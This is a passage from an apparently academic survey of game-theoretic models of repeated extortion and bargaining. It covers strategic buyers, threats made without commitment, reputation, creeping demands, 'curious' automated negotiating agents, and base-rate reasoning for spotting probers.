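Computer scientists have asked how Kleinberg and Leighton's search must change if the buyer knows the algorithm and plans against it. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* says that a buyer lies when it refuses a price below its valuation, and points out that a little lying is enough to defeat a binary search, the halving method. If the delivery firm refuses 50, the halving threatener concludes that the firm's concession point is below 50 and never demands more than that again. If the firm also refuses 25, no later demand exceeds 25. A target with a concession point close to 100 can permanently halve what it pays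 with one lie. The seller's loss then grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Ordinary regret does not measure this loss, because it compares a seller's income with what the best fixed price would have earned given the buyer's actual answers. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) describes a buyer that refuses everything above some tiny price. The seller learns to charge that price, and its regret is small because no other fixed price would have earned more from those answers. The paper therefore defines *strategic regret* as the difference between the seller's income and what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer.

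By this measure, the seller can succeed only if the buyer is less patient than the seller. Amin and colleagues define the buyer's horizon as the sum of its discount factors over all rounds. A monthly factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of up to 10 months, and 0.99 gives up to 100. They prove that any algorithm's strategic regret is at least on the order of this horizon. If the buyer does not discount at all, the horizon is as long as the game, and the seller keeps losing a fixed share of its potential income. In online advertising, it is reasonable to assume that buyers are less patient than sellers. An advertiser wants to reach people who have just looked at its product, and an advertisement for a film is almost worthless long after the release. A delivery firm has no such reason to be less patient than the man who visits it.

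Amin and colleagues' algorithm starts at the highest possible price, lowers it slightly after each refusal and fixes it after the first acceptance. The buyer has to give up many purchases to bring the price down far. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* instead keeps Kleinberg and Leighton's faster search but repeats any refused price for several rounds before lowering it, so that the buyer loses more by lying. A more patient buyer requires more repeats. In the 20-or-60 example, a threatener who wants a weak target to pay 50 has to hold that demand for three months if the target's discount factor is 0.5, and for 36 months if it is 0.9. A strong target would refuse all 36 times, and an extortionist would have to carry out the threat each time.

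Drutsa found an algorithm that never lowers its price. A refusal can stop the price from rising but cannot bring it down, so the buyer has much less reason to lie. Under mild conditions on how the buyer discounts, the algorithm's strategic regret grows only as log log *T*, the same order as Kleinberg and Leighton's against a myopic buyer, and the algorithm does not need to know the number of rounds in advance. Drutsa also shows that, among algorithms that otherwise treat each answer as final, two price cuts can be enough to make the loss grow in proportion to *T*.

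These successes are consistent with Hart and Tirole because the seller in all three papers commits to every future demand. It announces its algorithm at the start and follows it even when a refusal has made a lower price look more profitable. A website can make this commitment by running fixed software, but a threatener that decides afresh each month cannot.

### When only some targets look ahead

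Some targets will pay whenever the demand is below their concession point, because they do not plan ahead or do not realise that anyone is keeping a record. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) includes both such naive buyers and sophisticated ones who look ahead. The seller cannot tell what the buyer's valuation is or which kind of buyer it faces.

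In a two-round game, the seller's expected income on the scale of 0 to 100 is 57 if all buyers are naive and 45 if all are sophisticated. It is lowest, about 44, when roughly 63 percent of buyers are sophisticated. Above that share, replacing some sophisticated buyers with naive ones reduces the seller's income. Naive buyers never bluff, so having more of them makes refusals more believable and increases what a sophisticated buyer can gain by bluffing.

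The effect reverses when the rounds continue forever. Earlier work focused on an equilibrium in which the seller always charges the lowest possible valuation and learns nothing. If that valuation is 0, the seller gives the good away. Patel and colleagues show that even a tiny share of naive buyers rules out this equilibrium, because the seller could always earn something from them by charging a positive price.

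In their example of what can replace it, the buyer's valuation is 1, 10 or 20 with equal probability, the discount factor is 2/3, and nearly all buyers are sophisticated. The seller opens at 2. A buyer with a valuation of 20 accepts and then faces a price of 10 in every later round, while the others refuse and then face a price of 1. Accepting gives the buyer with a valuation of 20 a gain of 18 at once and 10 in each later round, worth 38 in total after discounting. Refusing would bring 19 in each later round, which is also worth 38. The seller expects 8.67, compared with 3 if it never learned anything and 20 if it could commit.

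The buyer in this example reveals itself because the seller leaves it half of its valuation afterwards, whereas the weak target in the 20-or-60 example keeps nothing. The seller does not go on to charge 20, because sophisticated buyers would refuse and there are too few naive ones to make up for that. The same equilibrium exists even without naive buyers. The conclusion that patient targets reveal nothing therefore holds when there is a known last round, but without one it depends on what each side expects the other to do after a payment. Patel and colleagues also prove that in equilibria like this one, with continuous valuations and a discount factor of δ, the seller earns at least δ(1 − δ) of what it could earn with commitment from sophisticated buyers. When δ is 0.9, that minimum is only 9 percent.

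### When the threatener has a secret too

So far the target has known everything about the threatener. In Hwang's (2025) *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference*, each side has private information. In each period, a proposer makes an offer *a* and a vetoer accepts or rejects it. If the vetoer accepts, it gets *a* minus its own minimum, and the proposer gets what the deal is worth to it minus *a*. If the vetoer rejects, both get nothing for that period. Hwang calls it brinkmanship when the proposer opens with an offer that some types of vetoer will reject.

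In one example, an employer makes a union a wage offer every year. The union's minimum is 10 if it is weak, and 18 or 20 otherwise. The work is worth 40 to the employer with probability 0.2, and 14 otherwise. In the equilibrium with brinkmanship, both types of employer open with the same offer. A weak union accepts it, and a union with a higher minimum rejects it. After an acceptance, the employer offers 10 every year. After a rejection, an employer that values the work at 40 raises its offer to 20, while one that values it at 14 offers 10 and gets no agreement.

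By accepting, the weak union gives up the chance of an offer of 20 every year, and the opening offer has to compensate it for this. Writing *L* and *H* for the lowest and highest minimum, *f* for the chance that the employer is the one that can afford *H*, and δ for the union's discount factor, Hwang puts the opening offer at

*a* = *L* + *f* × δ/(1 − δ) × (*H* − *L*).

With a discount factor of 0.75, this comes to 10 + 0.2 × 3 × 10, or 16. The weak union gets 6 more than its minimum for one year and only its minimum after that. The offer must also be below *H*, because otherwise every type of union would accept it and the employer would learn nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives 28, which is not below *H*, so brinkmanship of this kind is impossible.

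If the union were sure that the employer could afford 20, *f* would be 1, and the offer would be below *H* only for a discount factor under one half, the same cutoff as in the 20-or-60 example. A target's doubt about whether holding out will bring better terms therefore makes it cheaper for the threatener to learn its type. A patient target may reveal its type to a threatener that probably cannot afford to relent, even though it would conceal its type from one that certainly can.

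Hwang uses this compensation to explain why brinkmanship so often fails. A vetoer knows that giving in once will bring worse offers later, so it holds out unless the proposer compensates it enough, which may be impossible or not worth it to the proposer. This convincingly explains why proposers never make some attempts, but it is less useful for explaining how often actual attempts fail. In the equilibrium, the weak vetoer always accepts, so brinkmanship succeeds exactly as often as the vetoer is weak.

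How often that is depends on the proposer's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral employer that values the work at 40 and also has a discount factor of 0.75 will open with 16 only if the chance of a weak union is at least 37 percent. A more risk-averse employer needs better odds, while one that likes risk will accept worse ones. Hwang proves that, when the vetoer is patient enough and the compensation is affordable, the equilibrium with brinkmanship exists only if the proposer's risk aversion is below a certain level. In one numerical example, a risk-neutral proposer refrains and only one that strongly likes risk goes ahead. We would then expect frequent failures, because the proposers who try are the ones willing to accept poor odds.

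In the alternative equilibrium the proposer takes no such risk. An employer that can afford 20 offers 20 every year, and one that can't afford 20 offers 10. The weak union therefore believes that an employer offering 10 can pay no more, and accepts without compensation. This makes deception cheaper, so the honest equilibrium exists only when the chance of a weak union is lower, at most one third in the example. Between one third and 37 percent neither equilibrium exists, because an employer would be tempted to probe a union that trusted it, but not one that expected the probe and wanted 16.

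When the employer's valuation of the work is also secret, the union finds it harder to conceal its concession point. The three types of union might try to hide their differences by all insisting on 20. But an employer that values the work at 14 can never pay that, and if it keeps offering 12 year after year, a weak union has good reason to believe that it can't pay 20 and would give up 2 a year by refusing. Hwang shows that this rules out an equilibrium in which all types insist on the same minimum, unless the union can announce the minimum beforehand in a way that is hard to take back.

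## When repeated threats keep extracting payments

So far the delivery firm has mostly assumed that the van will burn if it refuses to pay. But a threatener that returns every month needs the firm to believe the threat each time, even though carrying it out would hurt the threatener too.

### Threats without commitment

Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, study a threatener who cannot commit to carrying out the threat if the target refuses, or to holding back if the target pays. They also assume that the threatener can carry out the threat only once. To adapt the delivery firm example to this case, suppose the man threatens to burn down the firm's depot. Losing the depot would be a one-time cost of 600, as much as paying 60 a month forever at a discount factor of 0.9.

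If the man would lose 200 by burning the depot, perhaps because he might go to prison, the threat fails. After a refusal, he does better to walk away and lose nothing. Burning the depot would not win him later payments, because he would have nothing left to threaten. The firm knows that he will walk away, so it pays nothing. He faces the same choice every month, so repeating the threat does not help him.

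Now suppose a competitor has offered the man 100 to burn the depot, so he would gain from the fire. If both sides know that his visits stop after 12 months, he will burn the depot in month 12 whatever the firm has paid him, so the firm pays nothing that month. In month 11, waiting a month for the 100 is worth only 90 to him, so he would burn the depot then too, whatever the firm had paid. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month. He therefore burns the depot in the first month and the firm pays nothing, although it would have paid him several times the competitor's offer to spare the depot.

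If there is no known last month, the firm can buy him off a little at a time. If it pays *p* every month, then just after each payment the man expects further payments worth 9*p*. He prefers these to the competitor's 100 if *p* is above 11.1. At that rate the firm pays about 111 in total to save a depot worth 600. If it misses a payment, both sides expect no more payments, and the man burns the depot.

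A single large payment would not work, because the man would still gain 100 from the fire after taking it. Schwarz and Sonin note that several medieval cities bought peace from stronger neighbours with annual contributions. They also mention a legend in which a lump sum did work, because the citizens of Rome gave Attila the Hun all their gold and so left him less reason to conquer the city.

In the depot example, any monthly payment between 11.1 and 60 can keep the peace if both sides expect it. Schwarz and Sonin find a much narrower result when the threat is all-or-nothing, time is continuous, and payments can change only gradually. If payments fall slightly below the expected level, the threatener still does better by collecting them than by carrying out the threat, so the target can let them fall until the threatener is indifferent between the two. The target then keeps the whole gain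 from peace, and the threatener gets only what carrying out the threat would have been worth.

Even then, the payments may rise over time if they make the threatener stronger. In one of Schwarz and Sonin's examples, a threatener receiving payments at a rate *c* could start a war and get 1 + *c*/(1 + *c*) instead. Each increase in *c* makes war more attractive, so the payments must rise again, but by ever smaller amounts, and they level off at about 1.62. These payments can prevent war if neither side minds risk. If both are risk-averse, the target may find the large later payments so painful that it would rather fight at the start, and then no stream of payments can keep the peace.

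### Dividing the threat

The man who would lose 200 by burning the depot can still make the firm pay if he has a less drastic option. Suppose he can throw a burning bottle over the wall, which destroys the depot half the time. He loses 100 on average with each throw. But if the depot survives, he can still threaten it, and the firm has seen that he is willing to throw.

Suppose the firm expects him to throw a bottle after every refusal, and would never pay again if he once failed to. At 54.5 a month, paying forever costs the firm 545 in today's terms. If it refuses once, it has an even chance of losing 600 and an even chance of keeping the depot and resuming payments next month, which costs 491 in today's terms. The average is also about 545, so the firm will pay up to 54.5 a month. The man risks 100 on average for an even chance of keeping payments worth 491 to him, so he does better by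 throwing than by giving up.

The man can extract less if the chance of a fire is too low or too high. At 5 percent, the firm would pay up to about 21 a month. At 72 percent, it would pay almost 58, close to the 60 that a certain and believable threat could extract. Above 72 percent, the man would lose more from a throw than the payments it might preserve, so the firm pays nothing. In Schwarz and Sonin's model, the threatener gets nearly the whole amount even with a small risk, because he can repeat the dangerous act at short intervals until the payments resume.

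One example is Eon de Beaumont, an eighteenth-century French diplomat in London. After d'Eon feuded with the ambassador, d'Eon's superiors called for the diplomat to resign and return to France. D'Eon held secret correspondence about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain, and threatened to reveal it unless the king sent money and allowed d'Eon to stay in England. The French court found the demands ridiculous, since publication would have made d'Eon a despised traitor in both countries. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with small pieces of the correspondence and vague hints about the rest, and France granted both demands.

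However, the threatener must be able to keep dividing the harm. Schwarz and Sonin point out that a blackmailer who can do harm only a fixed number of times still gets nothing if each act leaves him worse off. Suppose the man can slash one tyre, then smash one windscreen, then burn one van. Once only the van is left, the firm will ignore his threat, because carrying it out would hurt him and gain him nothing. Smashing the windscreen therefore wouldn't help him extract a later payment, so the firm ignores that threat too, and for the same reason it ignores the threat to the tyre.

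Even a threat that can be divided endlessly into smaller ones doesn't guarantee payment, though it makes payment possible. The man throws bottles only if he expects this to make the firm resume paying, and the firm has no reason to pay if it expects him not to throw any. In some equilibria, the threatener also takes the dangerous step every few years even though the target has paid, because it would lose its credibility if it stopped.

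### A reputation with many targets

A threatener can sometimes use one target to frighten the next, even if it has only one threat per target, can't carry out that threat in parts, and would be hurt by carrying it out. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) models a threatener that visits a series of targets once each. Every target sees what happened to the earlier ones. There is a small chance that the threatener is "tough" and punishes every refusal. Otherwise it is "weak" and takes into account the harm it would suffer from punishing.

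Suppose that a gang visits ten delivery firms. Each firm would lose 60 in a fire, and each fire costs a weak gang 20. The firms start out believing that there is a 1 percent chance that the gang is tough. Dal Bó and colleagues' formulas then give the following payments:

| Firms left, including this one | Chance of a fire after a refusal | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 5 | Certain | 60 |
| 4 | 48% | 28.8 |
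| 3 | 12% | 7.2 |
| 2 | 3% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.6 |

When five firms are left and one refuses, a weak gang can spend 20 on a fire and still expect 38.4 from the last four. If it let the refusal pass, it would reveal its weakness and get nothing from them. With four firms left, a fire would protect payments of only 9.6 if firms still saw a 1 percent chance that the gang was tough, so a weak gang sets one only some of the time. Because a weak gang might not have set a fire, a firm that sees one raises its estimate to about 2 percent, and the next firm pays more.

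A gang that would lose money on every fire thus collects 398 without setting one. Even with only two firms and the same 1 percent doubt, a weak gang could expect 2.4, whereas Shavell and Spier's threatener gets nothing. Dal Bó and colleagues also allow for some targets that refuse any terms. The threatener cannot identify these targets in advance, and it punishes them to keep its reputation with the rest.

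Dal Bó and colleagues apply their model to a legal dispute about judges who take bribes. Ian Ayres argued that if a judge turns out to have extorted defendants, those who did not pay should get new trials, because the judge may have sentenced them more harshly to frighten later defendants. Judge Richard Posner doubted that such judges do this. Ayres pointed out that one of them, Thomas Maloney, had sentenced more people to death than any other judge in Cook County. Dal Bó and colleagues say their model settles the debate, but it establishes only that a corrupt judge has a motive to give harsher sentences to defendants who refuse to pay, even with just a few cases left. Showing that a particular judge acted on this motive requires evidence about the sentences. The motive also depends on later defendants knowing who refused to pay, and they may not know, because demands for bribes, unlike sentences,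 usually aren't public.

### When refusing ends the relationship

An employer makes a simpler threat by telling a worker to do a task or leave. If the worker does the task, the employer can ask for more next month, but a refusal ends the relationship for good. A shopkeeper who would rather close than keep paying for protection is in the same position as the worker. In both cases, the concession point is the most the target would give up in a single month rather than leave.

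In such relationships, each demand drives out the targets least willing to bear it, so those who remain can bear more. Tirole (2016) calls this positive selection in *From Bottom of the Barrel to Cream of the Crop*. It is the reverse of a one-off sale, in which the keenest buyers buy first and leave the seller with customers who will pay less. Tirole found that, if concession points stay fixed, the threatener does best by repeating the demand it would make in a single round rather than raising it every month.

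Suppose that targets' concession points are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A demand of 50 earns the most in a single month and drives out half of the targets. The threatener now knows that everyone left would pay at least 50, and considers asking for 60. Of the remaining targets, 80 percent would pay the extra 10, a gain of 8 per remaining target, but 20 percent would leave and stop paying 50, a loss of 10. If the threatener had asked for 60 instead of 50 at the start, the gain would have been 4 per original target and the loss 5. The ratio is the same because the targets who left at 50 would also have left at 60. The threatener learns something about the remaining targets from these departures, but still would not profit from raising the demand.

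Bluffing does not help the target in this setting. The target can look stronger only by leaving, and then it gets no better offer. Staying in the hope of a lower demand does not help either, as Gieczewski (2023) explains in *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship* when setting out Tirole's result. Suppose the target expects demands of 60 and then 40 over two months and gives both months equal weight. Targets with concession points below 50, the average, would leave at once. All the targets remaining in the second month would be willing to pay at least 50, so the threatener would have no reason to drop to 40.

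A threatener can gain a great deal from being able to commit in advance when refusing only postpones the next demand. In the setting considered here, however, it gains from commitment only if the target is more patient than it is. It could then promise very low demands in the distant future to persuade the target to accept high ones now.

*Taxing Identity* (Saleh and Tirole, 2021) compares a prediction of this kind with the history of the poll tax on non-Muslims in Egypt between 641 and 1170. Coptic Christians could escape the tax by converting to Islam, and the death penalty for apostasy made conversion irreversible. If the rulers had wanted only money, conversions should have come early, with hardly any tax increases afterwards. But tax increases and waves of conversion continued after 661, though they became less frequent, and revenue from the tax fell.

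Saleh and Tirole conclude that some rulers wanted converts as well as revenue. They found that poll tax increases were 29 percent more likely under pious caliphs, defined as those not known for drinking alcohol. Medieval chronicles are an imperfect guide to piety, but the fall in revenue is hard to explain if rulers cared only about money. A threatener that would be glad to see the target leave can keep raising its demands even when one that wanted only money would hold them steady.

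### Small shocks and creeping demands

Tirole's result changes if the target's willingness to pay varies slightly from month to month. Gieczewski adds a small shock that the target feels before answering but the threatener cannot see when making its demand. For example, a worker may find this month's task harder than the employer expected, or may have just received a job offer.

Suppose concession points lie evenly between 50 and 100, as they do after the first demand in the example above. Each month a shock between −5 and 5, with every value equally likely, adds to the burden of the demand. Even the least willing target will pay 45, because the worst shock only makes the demand feel like 50. If the threatener asks for 46, it loses the target only if the target's concession point is below 51, which has a 2 percent chance, and the shock is above 4, which has a 10 percent chance. When both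 are true, the target leaves half the time, so the risk is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.1 percent.

Asking for 45 + *s* instead of 45 brings in *s* more but drives the target away with probability *s*²/1000, for increases of up to 10. Doubling the increase doubles the gain but quadruples the risk, so some small increase is always worth trying. At a discount factor of 0.9, a relationship that pays 45 a month is worth 450. Asking for 46 for one month therefore gains 1, against an average loss of about 0.45, while asking for 48 gains 3, against an average loss of about 4. Without shocks, raising a safe demand of 50 to 51 would drive away 2 percent of targets immediately. Even if the increase were permanent, it would gain 9.8 on average and lose 10.

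The small risks add up because they change which targets remain. At a demand of 46, a target with a concession point of 50 has a 10 percent chance of leaving each month, so 92 percent of such targets have left after two years. Those that remain are less likely to leave at 46, so a slightly higher demand becomes worth the risk. Gieczewski proves that when the target considers only the present month, this process continues until the target leaves, whatever its concession point.

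The gradually rising demands in Gieczewski's model look like salami tactics to an observer. Demands also rise gradually in Schwarz and Sonin's model, but they do so because each payment makes the threatener stronger. In Gieczewski's model, the target stays as strong as it was and eventually walks out.

"Eventually" can be a very long time. In slides from December 2023, Gieczewski gives an approximate formula for the speed, assuming that the target ignores the future and that the threatener learns each month's shock afterwards. Let θ be the lowest concession point the target might still have, η the largest shock and δ the threatener's discount factor. Let *h* be the density of concession points at θ among the targets that remain, which is 1/(100 − θ) in this example. The chance that the target leaves in a given month is then about

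η*h* × [(1 − δ)/(*h*θ − δ)]².

At a discount factor of 0.9, this comes to 0.35 percent a month when θ is 60 and 0.05 percent when it is 75. At these rates, the lowest remaining concession point would take about 17 years to rise from 60 to 70. A more patient threatener moves even more slowly because it has more to lose.

The demands can also jump. Suppose that 80 percent of targets have concession points spread evenly between 40 and 60, and the other 20 percent between 80 and 100. With very small shocks, the threatener starts near 40 and raises the demand gradually. By the time the lowest remaining concession point reaches about 58, so few targets from the lower group are left that demanding about 80 is just as profitable. The threatener then jumps to 80, with a 28 percent chance that the target leaves at once. A long run of small increases may therefore come before a crisis, even if nothing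 about the target has changed.

#### Patience, commitment and bright lines

When the target looks ahead, the outcome depends on how patient it is, whether the threatener can bind itself, and what the target can observe:

| Can the threatener commit to future demands? | The target | Does the target leave for certain in the end? |
|---|---|---|
| Either way | Ignores the future | Yes |
| Yes | Is less patient than the threatener | Yes |
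| Yes | Is at least as patient | No |
| No | Sees only the demand and shock combined | Yes, if shocks near the maximum are rare |
| No | Sees the demand itself | Not necessarily |

If a threatener announces its future demands, a planned increase may drive targets away long before it happens. But impatient targets hardly react to an increase far in the future. If their monthly discount factor is 0.9 and the threatener's is 0.95, an increase five years away counts about 26 times as much for the threatener as for them, so the threatener plans it anyway. If targets are at least as patient as the threatener, those that have been close to leaving for many months react strongly enough to stop the threatener from driving everyone out.

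When a threatener cannot commit, the target may take a small increase in the demand as a sign of larger ones to come. This can discourage creeping demands, even though the threatener no longer has to worry about targets that have already left. In the example with two groups of targets, an increase from 57 to 58 might bring the threatener close to the point where it would jump to 80. A target that expects this jump may leave at the first small increase, and a threatener that expects this reaction may not try such an increase. Gieczewski compares this to a *bright line*, a limit such as the use of chemical weapons that one side treats as a signal for a harsh response. The target cannot bind itself to respond harshly, so the line holds only if crossing it suggests that much worse will follow.

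Bright lines are hard to defend when the target cannot see what the threatener intended. A worker who faces a slightly harder job this month may not know whether the employer made it harder on purpose. The employer can therefore pass off most small increases as bad luck. Gieczewski also shows that the target eventually leaves if a small increase leads it to expect only small increases later. Whether such relationships generally work this way is an open question.

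Patience does not always protect the target. In an example without commitment that Gieczewski solves exactly, a more patient target is more willing to tolerate a bad month because it values the option of staying. The threatener then demands more, and the chance that the target leaves stays the same. Milder protests, such as expelling an ambassador or imposing sanctions, do not remove the problem in the model either. A target that can choose from a limited set of responses, each with some risk of ending the relationship, still eventually leaves under much the same conditions.

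Both sides can benefit if the threatener sees each shock before making its demand. It can then ask for less in a bad month, and demands do not creep up in the same way.

### Demands that rise after an investment

A threatener may also raise its demand because the target has become easier to exploit since the previous demand. In 1966, when Gulf Oil had invested $200 million in South Korea, the governing party asked the company for $1 million towards its election campaign. Four years later, it asked for $10 million. *The Economics of Repeated Extortion* (Choi and Thum, 1998) uses this case to introduce a model in which an official sells an entrepreneur a licence to open a business and later demands a second payment to renew it. By then, the entrepreneur has invested money in the business and cannot recover it.

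Suppose that opening a business costs 19, that entrepreneurs would earn between 0 and 100 a year with every amount equally likely, and that next year's money counts for 0.9 of this year's. An official who could commit to a fixed price would do best by asking for 45 in both years, and those who expected to earn at least 55 a year would enter. Without commitment, the official will ask for 55 in the second year, because everyone who entered can pay it and the 19 is already spent. Entrepreneurs foresee this, so to attract the same number, the official can ask for only 36 in the first year, which is below the second-year price by exactly the cost of opening the business.

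Discounted over the two years, bribes of 36 and then 55 are worth the same as two bribes of 45. The official collects the same amount, and the same 45 percent of entrepreneurs enter. In this version of the model, the official's inability to keep a promise makes the bribes rise but does not reduce investment further. Because entrepreneurs are anonymous, the official also can't use the first payment to tailor the second demand. Gulf's two payments fit this explanation, but they also fit probing, since the party had learned that Gulf would pay $1 million.

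If the discount has to be very large, the official may have to pay entrepreneurs to enter, and some might take the money without investing. Choi and Thum think such payments can work when the investment is in physical capital, because the official can check that it has been made or provide the capital directly.

The damage comes when entrepreneurs can choose how to invest. Suppose they can rent equipment for 12 a year instead of buying it for 19 at the start. Renting for two years costs 22.8 in today's terms, so it is wasteful for anyone who plans to stay. But if an entrepreneur who earns 55 a year buys, the bribes and the equipment take everything she earns. If she rents, she keeps 7 in the first year and closes when the official comes back for 55. Choi and Thum call this a "fly-by-night" strategy. Sinking less money into the business lowers her concession point in the second year.

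The official then cannot settle on a second-year demand that entrepreneurs can predict. If they expected a high demand, too many would rent and leave. If they expected a low one, they would buy their equipment, and the official would be tempted to ask for more. Choi and Thum show that in equilibrium the official varies the second demand at random. They offer this as an explanation for why businesses in corrupt countries complain that demands are arbitrary as well as high. In Indonesia, for example, a 1970s study described the "prices" of corruption as highly unstable.

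## Telling a prober from an ordinary bargainer

South Korea's governing party could have made its two demands on Gulf Oil to probe for the company's concession point, in response to Gulf's sunk investment, or because the party needed more money the second time. Gulf would have seen the same two demands in each case.

A prober differs from an ordinary bargainer in motive. An ordinary bargainer values only the deal, while a prober also values the reply because it can use it in later rounds. One test is whether the threatener would have made the same demand if it knew it would forget the answer. The halving threatener would not have asked the delivery firm for 75 straight after collecting 50. By this test, probing is a matter of degree. A threatener that goes up only to 56.25 gives up very little, so its demands look almost like an ordinary bargainer's, even though it learns a good deal from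 them.

The firm can't apply the test itself because it doesn't know what the threatener believes. Suppose the threatener initially thought the firm's concession point was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 150. After the firm pays 50, a demand of 75 is simply the one with the highest expected payment that month.

### Curious and secretive agents

Buron, Ductor and Guessoum (2018), in *Curiosity-Aware Bargaining*, build these motives into a model of automated negotiation. A buyer and a seller exchange price proposals until one of them accepts or breaks off the talks. An *uncurious* agent cares only about the final price. A *curious* agent also values the information in the other side's proposals, and a *secretive* agent dislikes giving information away in its own. An agent can be both curious and secretive.

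For their experiments, Buron and colleagues turned these attitudes into a formula. Let *v* be the most the buyer would pay before the talks start, *k* the number of proposals it has made, and *n* a constant that sets how fast information adds up. A curious buyer multiplies *v* by log base *n* of (*n* + *k*), a secretive buyer divides *v* by the same number, and an uncurious buyer leaves *v* alone. If the talks fail, the buyer gains or loses the difference between the adjusted value and *v*. With *v* at 60, *n* at 100 and 100 proposals made, the formula gives:

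| Buyer | Most it would now pay | Value of ending without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Uncurious | 60 | 0 |
| Curious | 69 | 9 |
| Secretive | 52 | −8 |

The curious buyer benefits from what it learns even when the negotiation fails. Buron and colleagues conclude that a good strategy for it is to prolong the talks as long as possible and then reject the deal. But it also becomes willing to pay more as the talks go on, so it may accept a price that an ordinary buyer would refuse. The secretive buyer has no interest in learning anything, but it becomes tougher and tends to leave early. A counterparty that leaves may therefore have been trying to avoid being probed.

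Buron and colleagues averaged each experiment over 10,000 randomly generated negotiations. Curious agents made negotiations longer and prices higher. Secretive agents did worse against curious agents than against others, and on average they would have done better not bargaining, because many negotiations failed after they had already revealed something. The formula accounts for much of this. No agent used what it had learned in a later negotiation, so the results show how agents behave if they value information, but not how much it is worth. Buron and colleagues also propose bargaining rules that limit what curious agents can learn.

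### Signs and their innocent explanations

A target can only look for behaviour that is more common among probers than among other bargainers. In Buron and colleagues' model, for example, a curious seller may pretend to need a price far above its real minimum. If the buyer agrees, the seller makes a large profit, and if not, it has still collected information without losing anything. A curious agent may also choose concessions that prolong the talks, or misstate its limit to be matched with as many partners as possible and then cancel once it has learned enough.

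Governments use a related tactic. *Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of how states expand by small steps, quotes Schelling's remark that one tests a commitment by "probing it in a noncommittal way" and calls the trespass an accident if it meets resistance. The study adds that even a failed step can bring useful intelligence about a rival's interests and willingness to compete, so the state, like the curious buyer, can gain from failure.

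| Sign | Why a prober might show it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Demands rise after every concession | Each payment shows that the last demand was not too high | Costs have risen, or the payments have made the threatener stronger |
| The counterparty walks away once it finds a limit | It has learned what it wanted to know | The limit is too low for it, or it has a better offer |
| Demands bear no relation to cost or need | It chooses demands that divide the range of possible concession points | The target can't see the costs, or the counterparty starts high to leave room to come down |
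| Many parallel talks and few deals | Each conversation adds information | It is comparing offers |
| It backs down when resisted and calls the demand a mistake | It keeps the answer and avoids retaliation | It made a mistake |

Rising demands are probably the weakest evidence of probing in the table. Gieczewski's threatener raises its demands because the less willing targets have gradually left, and Choi and Thum's official does so because the entrepreneur has sunk money into the business. An ordinary seller who gets a quick yes will also suspect that the price was too low, even if the seller didn't name that price to test the buyer.

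Walking away is stronger evidence of probing if the counterparty has just been offered the terms it asked for. Suppose a buyer offers 50, the seller agrees, and the buyer disappears. An ordinary buyer who valued the good at more than 50 would be giving up a gain, while a prober would have learned that the seller will take 50. The buyer may have found a better offer elsewhere, but that is less plausible if the buyer does this with every seller.

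Demands that follow a search pattern can also reveal a prober. A firm that keeps records can check whether each demand falls midway in the range its earlier answers left open. Ordinary hagglers also split the difference, but usually between the two sides' latest offers.

A prober that knows which signs the target looks for can avoid some of them. It can raise its demands in small steps, as cautious search does, or invent a cost to explain each increase. *Salami Tactics* points out that an expanding state has a strong incentive to present its actions as legitimate and its ambitions as limited, because this helps those in the rival government who want to let the matter pass.

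### How much a sign proves

Suppose that 10 percent of counterparties are probers, and that a suspicious pattern, such as a run of rising demands with no visible reason, appears in 80 percent of probers and 20 percent of ordinary bargainers. Among 1,000 counterparties, 80 of the 100 probers show the pattern, and so do 180 of the 900 ordinary bargainers. A counterparty that shows the pattern therefore has a 31 percent chance (80/260) of being a prober. The pattern is four times as common among probers, but most counterparties that show it are ordinary bargainers because ordinary bargainers outnumber probers nine to one.

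The answer depends heavily on this starting proportion, called the *base rate*:

| Share of probers among all counterparties | Chance of a prober if the pattern appears | Chance of a prober if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 31% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 50% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |

The calculation is simpler in odds. The pattern multiplies the odds that the counterparty is a prober by 80/20, or 4, whatever the base rate. Odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, or 31 percent. A second sign with the same frequencies would multiply the odds by 4 again and raise the probability to 64 percent, but only if the two signs are independent within each group. An increase in costs that the target cannot see produces both rising demands and demands that seem unrelated to cost, so these two signs are not independent. If, among those who show the first sign, 90 percent of probers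 and 60 percent of ordinary bargainers also show the second, the second sign multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the probability from 31 to 40 percent.

If probers learn to hide the pattern and only 30 percent of them still show it, the probability that a counterparty who shows it is a prober falls to 14 percent. The target would then catch mostly ordinary bargainers, along with the clumsier probers.

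Nobody publishes a base rate for probers, so the target has to estimate from the situation how likely a probe is. A prober needs a later use for the concession point. A tourist buying a single carpet has none, so the merchant has little reason to suspect a probe, however strangely the tourist haggles. A customer who returns every month can use it in later purchases, and a dealer who bargains with many similar firms can apply what one firm reveals to the next.

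People in a long rivalry are likely to start with too high an estimate of the chance that the other side is a prober. *Salami Tactics* lists several reasons why leaders overestimate a rival's ambitions, including the strain of a crisis and a tendency to blame an adversary's unwelcome actions on hostile intent rather than on outside constraints. A leader who thinks that half of all counterparties are probers, when only a tenth are, will conclude from the pattern that there is an 80 percent chance of facing a prober, although the correct figure is 31 percent. Such mistakes can also escalate a conflict, because a target that punishes an ordinary bargainer as a prober gives that bargainer a reason to think the target hostile. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) analyses how uncertainty about an adversary's preferences and imperfect observation of its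 actions can start conflicts and make them spiral. Whether 31 percent is enough to justify refusing depends on how much harm comes from mistaking an ordinary bargainer for a prober, and from the reverse.

### When a small step reveals a great deal

The example treated the 80 and 20 percent as fixed. In practice, how often each type takes a suspicious step depends on how it expects the target to respond.

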